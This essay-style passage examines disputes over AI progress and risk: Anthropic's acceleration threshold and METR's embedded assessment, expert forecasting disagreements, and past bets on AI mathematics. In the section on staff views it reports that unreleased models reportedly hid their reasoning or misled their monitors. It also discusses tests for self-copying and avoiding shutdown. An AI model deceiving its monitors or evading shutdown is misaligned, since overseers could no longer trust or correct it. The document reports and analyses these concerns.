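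On 2 November, in documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The last two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

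Zinner sees a good reason to let expectations count. Benchmark scores rise only after researchers have done the work that raises them, so a company that waits for the scores may take precautions too late. But if expectations count, someone could accept every measurement Anthropic has made and still think the company is wrong to say it has met the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached the same conclusion without a forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared the public version of METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion about the present was firmer than Anthropic's, although she had seen much less of the evidence.

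### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could also share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is reasonable if the evidence shows how to make AI research faster, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

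| Conclusion | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | METR's estimates from the index, and how they vary with the method | A wide range of other evidence |
| AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up | METR's guess of about 80% | Most of METR's reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent more acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
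| Anthropic has met its threshold | The policy and the company's statement | Which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when |

Even the index is hard for outsiders to check. Few benchmarks link Anthropic's internal scores to Epoch's public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Some of the missing details would reveal very little if published. Anthropic reported a survey in which staff said that Mythos had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. As the title indicates, the answers could have changed a forecast.

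An outsider can still learn something from METR's verdict without seeing the data. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled a company's pace, which is odds of 1 to 4. The sceptic thinks the company would announce a doubling 90% of the time if it were real, and 30% of the time if it were not, because the news would impress investors. The announcement is three times as likely if the doubling is real, so it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If an independent evaluator would also announce a doubling 90% of the time if it were real, but only 10% of the time if it were not, its announcement would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%.

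*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Its donors may be people who worry about AI, which could bias it in the opposite direction. Neither possibility shows that the estimate is wrong, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to take both into account.

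### Who gains from which conclusion

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound dangerous so that they also sound impressive (Bloomberg Law, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). The company does have a commercial interest in AI that improves AI. As Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic makes such AI the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

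The public version of Anthropic's August report made the speed-up sound smaller than the private version did, which is odd if the company wanted to exaggerate its progress. A critic could answer that Anthropic had a different interest that month, because admitting to a doubling would have meant meeting its own safety threshold. The critic may be right, but if a company's interests can explain both overstatement and understatement, the critic can't use them to predict what it will report without saying beforehand which interest will be stronger.

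People with an interest in a conclusion can still be right about it. The sceptic in the example above was right to give the company's announcement less weight, but would have been wrong to ignore it. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about people who were surprised by METR's findings. Staff at the labs had been saying for months that they saw signs of rapid progress, and he thinks outsiders should have taken them more seriously.

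### What staff think of the unreleased models

The public learns about the strongest unreleased models partly from anonymous staff. In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them misleading accounts of it.

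These are reported opinions, and they do not show what share of staff agree. Alarmed staff may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

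Outsiders can check some claims about an unreleased model without using it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can read the proof. But outsiders cannot check in the same way whether a model misleads its monitors, because that evidence consists of internal logs and tests.

Access to private evidence does not fully explain the disagreement, because the people closest to these models also disagree about them. Mills's sources are divided on whether researchers can solve the control problem, and several believe that their own executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are. The executives may have seen different evidence from the researchers, but they also have different responsibilities and more to lose from a delay.

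### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have recently given outsiders more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Mowshowitz notes that embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that Anthropic is willing to adopt alone.

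OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. Before publication, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Delays can matter as much as redactions. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, shortly before the company went public. If METR had published it a month later, investors would already have bought shares without seeing it. The agreed scope also matters, because an evaluator given access to study one risk may never see the evidence about another.

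These arrangements should narrow disputes about the present, such as how fast a company's models are improving or how often its monitoring fails. Ambiguous evidence would slow this. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

### Different forecasts from the same evidence

METR's findings changed minds outside the company, as the private-evidence explanation predicts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and others. But reactions varied widely. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to speed up progress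 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Cotra's reasoning shows how much a forecast adds to the measurement it starts from. AI improves because developers train it with more computing power and find better algorithms. Suppose each contributed half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithmic progress would then have to become three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

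Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Cotra's estimate assumes that, with the same computing power, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour.

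She then argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An expert could accept METR's estimate but reject this step, for example because they expect too little computing power for experiments. Colleagues at METR likewise disagreed with Kwa's estimate of researchers' output.

After METR published its findings, Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, while Ege Erdil still thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was unlikely. With more access to Anthropic's data, both men could learn how fast the company is improving today, but not whether its researchers will run short of computing power or good ideas in 2028.

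## Why do forecasts stay apart after long debate?

Experts who look at the same evidence may still disagree because neither side has properly understood the other's reasoning. If so, weeks of careful argument should bring their forecasts closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

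Some readers blamed the format. In July 2023 Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. The institute had already run a second exercise that April and May, on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this exercise, an *adversarial collaboration* in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

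The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

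A sceptical group and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that five-point fall had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

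These forecasts are about risk, which depends only partly on what AI will be able to do. A forecaster must also judge what goals AI systems will have, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The two groups nearly agreed on one important capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

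### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap, beginning with Alexander's. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most questioned experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and had to summarise the other person's view.

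At the end of the debate, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to control advanced AI, and that competition would make companies careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one place and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Still, selection can't fully explain why so little changed. The sceptics had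 plenty of room to move up by a few points, but none finished above 2%.

Scholars in other fields have had more success with adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition was correct. The AI forecasters could not run a study to test their predictions about the year 2100.

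### The search for a crux

The groups might instead have had different expectations about the next few years. If so, the disagreement should shrink as those years pass. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four more detailed questions.

For each one, they gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if it did not, using the fact that a coherent forecast is a weighted average of the two cases:

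risk now = *q* × (risk if the event happens) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it doesn't)

Here *q* is the forecaster's probability for the event.

Many popular topics had little or no effect on the forecasts. The median person in either group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. Whether AI solved novel mathematical problems also made little difference. If it did, the median forecast would be 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. If it didn't, the medians would be about 24% and 0.10%. So even impressive new proofs by AI would probably not have brought the two groups' forecasts together.

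The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude from tests, by the end of 2030, that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, under the pseudonyms the researchers gave them.

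| | Chance of this finding | Risk now | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues expect that learning whether METR finds the abilities would remove about 5% of Yael and Blake's disagreement, or roughly one percentage point, if the two outcomes are weighted by a compromise between the pair's probabilities. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the case where METR doesn't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find them, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

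The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of doing so. Some of this caution follows from arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Small expected changes therefore don't show that the sceptics were stubborn.

Each group would learn a lot if people on its own side changed their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay the same. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. In the typical pair of one concerned person and one sceptic, finding out whether the researchers had done so would increase the disagreement by about 10%. This is mostly because both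 people expect the researchers not to change their minds, and the concerned person would become slightly more worried if they didn't.

The figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and they may not know. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned participants' median forecast was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After they thought for about an hour about a fuller version of the question, it was 17%. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy news. No one forecast how they would react if several surprising things happened together, and such a combination could matter much more than any single crux.

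### The mathematics of a shrinking gap

Rosenberg and colleagues show how informative the best questions were with two separate examples, one for a concerned participant at 25% and one for a sceptic at 1%. In both, the event has a 20% chance. Suppose the two examples are about the same event.

| | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
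| Sceptics | 20% | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 24 | 2.83 | 29.29 |

The event would almost close the gap, so it looks like an excellent crux, but it probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the gap will grow. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24 points, the same as today.

The same thing happens whenever both sides give the event the same probability *q*. Write *c*₁ and *c*₀ for the concerned group's risk if the event does and doesn't happen, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ for the sceptics'. Today's gap is

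[*q* × *c*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *c*₀] − [*q* × *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *s*₀]

and rearranging it gives

*q* × (*c*₁ − *s*₁) + (1 − *q*) × (*c*₀ − *s*₀).

The second line is the expected gap as long as the concerned group stays more worried in both cases. If the groups would swap places in one case, that difference is negative in the formula but is still a disagreement, so the expected gap is larger than today's. The expected gap is therefore never smaller than today's.

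The expected gap can shrink only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. For example, the concerned group might give it a 60% chance and the sceptics 10%.

| | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 25% | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptics | 10% | 1% | 7% | 0.33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | | 24 | 28 | 9.67 |

If the event has a 35% chance, halfway between the two estimates, the expected gap is 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 9.67, or about 16 points. The researchers instead use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 29% chance and an expected gap of about 15 points. The gap shrinks because part of the original disagreement was about whether the event would happen, and that part ends when everybody sees the outcome.

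An event does most to settle a dispute when people disagree only about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice sees a 1% chance of such growth and Bob sees a 44% chance, so either outcome would almost end their dispute. METR's finding would do much less to settle Yael and Blake's dispute, because they disagree mainly about what it would mean.

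In the 60% and 10% example, each group expects the other's forecast to move towards its own. The concerned group expects the sceptics' forecast to rise from 1% to 4.3% on average (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0.33), and the sceptics expect the concerned group's forecast to fall from 25% to 12.5% on average (0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 10). Neither group expects its own forecast to change on average, because anyone who did would have reason to change it now.

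Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a general version of this result. Under fairly standard assumptions, people who start with different beliefs each expect better evidence to bring the other's average belief closer to their own. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people think this way, using factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants who shared another person's starting belief expected new information to leave it unchanged on average. Those who disagreed expected the other person to move towards them, but only modestly, and hardly more when the information was more accurate. So two AI experts can sincerely call for the same test, each expecting it to persuade the other.

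### Danger in this century or a later one

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms caused by AI. These harms were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
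| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

On the original question, the concerned group's final forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics'. When the question covered a wider range of harms, still before 2100, the concerned group's forecast was less than five times as high as the sceptics', but the gap in percentage points was no smaller. Only lengthening the period reduced that gap, to 10 points.

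Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. The sceptics did expect AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but they argued that displacement would take much longer because some important tasks would keep needing people, robots would lag behind software, and society might not use everything it could build. They gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

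Agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that anyone is right, because nobody has a track record of forecasting over centuries. But it does show that the label "sceptic" can be misleading. One participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Like the adviser who would have agreed with Ada at 3%, this person could disagree about the probability but still agree about what to do.

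### Which past cases count?

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about how to predict anything unprecedented. Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. An insurer who knows only a driver's age can start from the accident rate of drivers that age.

Sceptics tended to compare AI with earlier technologies, which spread slowly and rarely did the harm that people had predicted. They also considered human extinction within a century an extraordinary claim, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group compared the arrival of advanced AI with the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. They thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent. Both groups were right about the history, but neither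 could use it to show that AI belongs with the cases they had chosen.

Sceptics also usually treated extinction as the outcome that requires a long chain of events, while concerned participants usually treated survival that way. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, again each with an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of extinction. Both methods can mislead, because a single chain counts only one route and there may be several routes to extinction or to survival.

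Sceptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. They accepted that an AI might seek power to achieve some other goal, but they wanted to see it happen before they considered it likely. Concerned participants answered that past cases are a poor guide to something this new, so forecasts have to rely more on theory.

Evidence can't show which of two theories is right when both predict the same thing. Suppose that on one theory people keep control of AI indefinitely, and on the other they lose it once AI far surpasses them. If both imply a 98% chance of no catastrophe by 2030, then reaching 2030 safely doesn't change their relative odds. The theories make different predictions only when AI is far more capable, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer. A sceptic can fairly reply that the same is true of any prediction of a distant catastrophe.

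Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. Both the sceptics and the other group were divided on this.

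Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the 2022 tournament. When people face no risk of an embarrassing result, they may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger begins only when AI becomes much more powerful. That belief doesn't as easily explain why the same people overestimated how worried others were about the distant future. The overestimate suggests that they may have been talking mostly to people who agreed with them.

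### If AI passed a harder test

A small survey from 2025 separates the question of how fast AI will improve from that of what will follow. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that *effective compute* would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If developers double their computing power and halve the amount their algorithms need, effective compute quadruples.

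The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. They would have learned little from AI succeeding on an existing set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected it to match people on those by 2027.

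METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of this disagreement. It would if AI succeeded, but failure could widen the gap. For example, if both groups gave AI a 25% chance of succeeding, then to be consistent with their current forecasts, the experts would have to say about 19.8% after a failure and the superforecasters about 4.7%, a gap of 15 points. This treats each group's medians as the forecasts of one person. The test would do more to reduce the expected gap if the groups disagreed about whether AI would pass it.

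Experts and superforecasters would still disagree about AI's consequences if AI progressed faster. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when told to assume that AI progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and doubted that even AGI could overcome physical obstacles and human intervention so quickly.

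The survey had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so it can only suggest where the disagreement lies. But in both the survey and the longer study, people with similar expectations about what AI will be able to do had very different expectations about the harm.

### Should they have moved closer?

Philosophers have debated whether people who disagree *ought* to converge if they are *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter in dispute.

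In 2007, David Christensen described two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Both should become much less confident, because one of them has made a mistake and neither has reason to think it was the other. Adam Elga argued the same year, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. Otherwise, people could absurdly conclude that they were the better judge just from how often the other person disagreed with them.

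Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better support for their answer, even if neither can tell. If both reasoned badly, meeting in the middle would hardly make their beliefs reasonable. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, but held that people should weigh it together with everything else they know.

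The sceptics and the concerned group knew each other's forecasts very well, but they had started from different reference classes. For this reason, a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to support moving their forecasts closer together does not apply to them. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, two perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with identical beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

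Even people who want to compromise have to choose how to average their forecasts. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the researchers use to combine probabilities of a crux, gives about 1.7%. A government that would act on a risk of 5% or more would act on the first figure but not the second.

It is also very hard to say who counts as a peer. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that were settled within two years. The concerned participants knew more about AI, and several also had good forecasting records. Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. That is a reason to trust them less on capabilities, but it is little evidence about whether AI would aim to harm people or whether governments would stop it.

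Elga noticed that people in moral and political disputes often do not regard each other as peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already thinks the other's judgment in that area is poor. The AI forecasters were in much the same position. A concerned participant who thought past technologies were a bad guide would consider a sceptic who relied on them a worse forecaster, and the sceptic would think the same of someone who relied on long theoretical arguments.

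This conclusion is convenient for both groups, since it lets each ignore the other. They need a standard that neither chose to favor its own side, and the obvious one is the accuracy of their forecasts. Most of the institute's cruxes will have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much the group that does better on those questions should be trusted about 2100.

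## What has settled past disputes about AI capability?

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of the 2022 tournament's 169 participants with the outcomes of the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. Those 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated how well AI would perform. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

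| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts thought the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. All four results together justify odds far below the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying their ratios, because the same improvements in language models helped to produce all four.

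The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may simply have expected faster technological progress, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

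Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. A forecaster who expects a break from the trend should therefore have a good reason, though assuming no change would have missed the Olympiad gold.

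Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The results showed whose benchmark forecasts had been more accurate, but they gave little reason to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had made their own forecasts about the Olympiad in November 2021. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and wanted a question that would be settled sooner and on which their views also differed. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

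Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of an existing challenge for AI systems. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He defined the hardest as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra while problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, it was problem 3. Silver and bronze medals would not count in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky rejected the challenge's rule that developers had to release the AI publicly beforehand, because an unreleased AI could still have the ability.

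*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page about the bet, includes a note one of the two men wrote before the 2025 results, giving more detail. He would concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems fully correctly. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language and make many attempts, but it had to choose one to submit for marking.

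OpenAI announced its result that month. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked through two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Google also announced a gold-level result. Both systems solved the same five of six problems, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve as yes. The problem they missed was much harder than the others, so the 2025 contest went against Christiano's forecast about gold but not his forecast about the hardest problem.

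Before the result, Christiano had worked out how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so a win would double the odds that Yudkowsky's judgment was better, which is one bit of evidence. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of failure at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano later cautioned that neither of them had thought about the question carefully enough to justify a doubling.

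The two men came to agree on whether AI could win gold, but this did little to resolve their larger disagreement. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested "a particular intuition I have about a field I haven't ever worked in". When the bet was settled, one reader commented that they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about. Christiano has become more worried since, though a high-school contest is unlikely to explain much of that change. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

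### "Don't believe the hype"

On 2 June 2026, Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. In a passage for policymakers headed "Don't believe the hype", the *Leiden Declaration* warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases.

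The authors warned that AI could produce plausible but wrong proofs, but they did not predict that it would fail at mathematics, and much of their case concerned values. They want human authors to take responsibility for results and give credit to earlier work. They object to companies training models on people's work without consent, and they worry that companies will decide which problems mathematicians study. Better proofs would not answer these objections. Michael Harris, one of the authors, protests in *"There's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, on his blog Silicon Reckoner, that journalists treated the declaration as a frightened response to an OpenAI result from two weeks earlier. The group had been discussing the release date for more than a month, and he thinks outrage or indignation describes some authors' feelings better than fear.

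Four months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved fewer than one in ten.

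This release bears out the declaration's warning about plausible errors, but anyone who took "Don't believe the hype" to mean that AI was weak at mathematics was badly wrong. Mathematicians had not expected AI to do this well. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of one result, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and checking them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine it would find the proofs itself within five years. Policymakers should still consult mathematicians about what a result means, but knowing mathematics doesn't seem to have made people good at predicting what AI would prove.

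### What a proof checker settles

On 26 October OpenAI announced more results. It had also written two of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. One of these proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day.

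The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false for its *n* variables satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better: for some constant *c* above zero, every method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

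2^(*a* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps,

where *a* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

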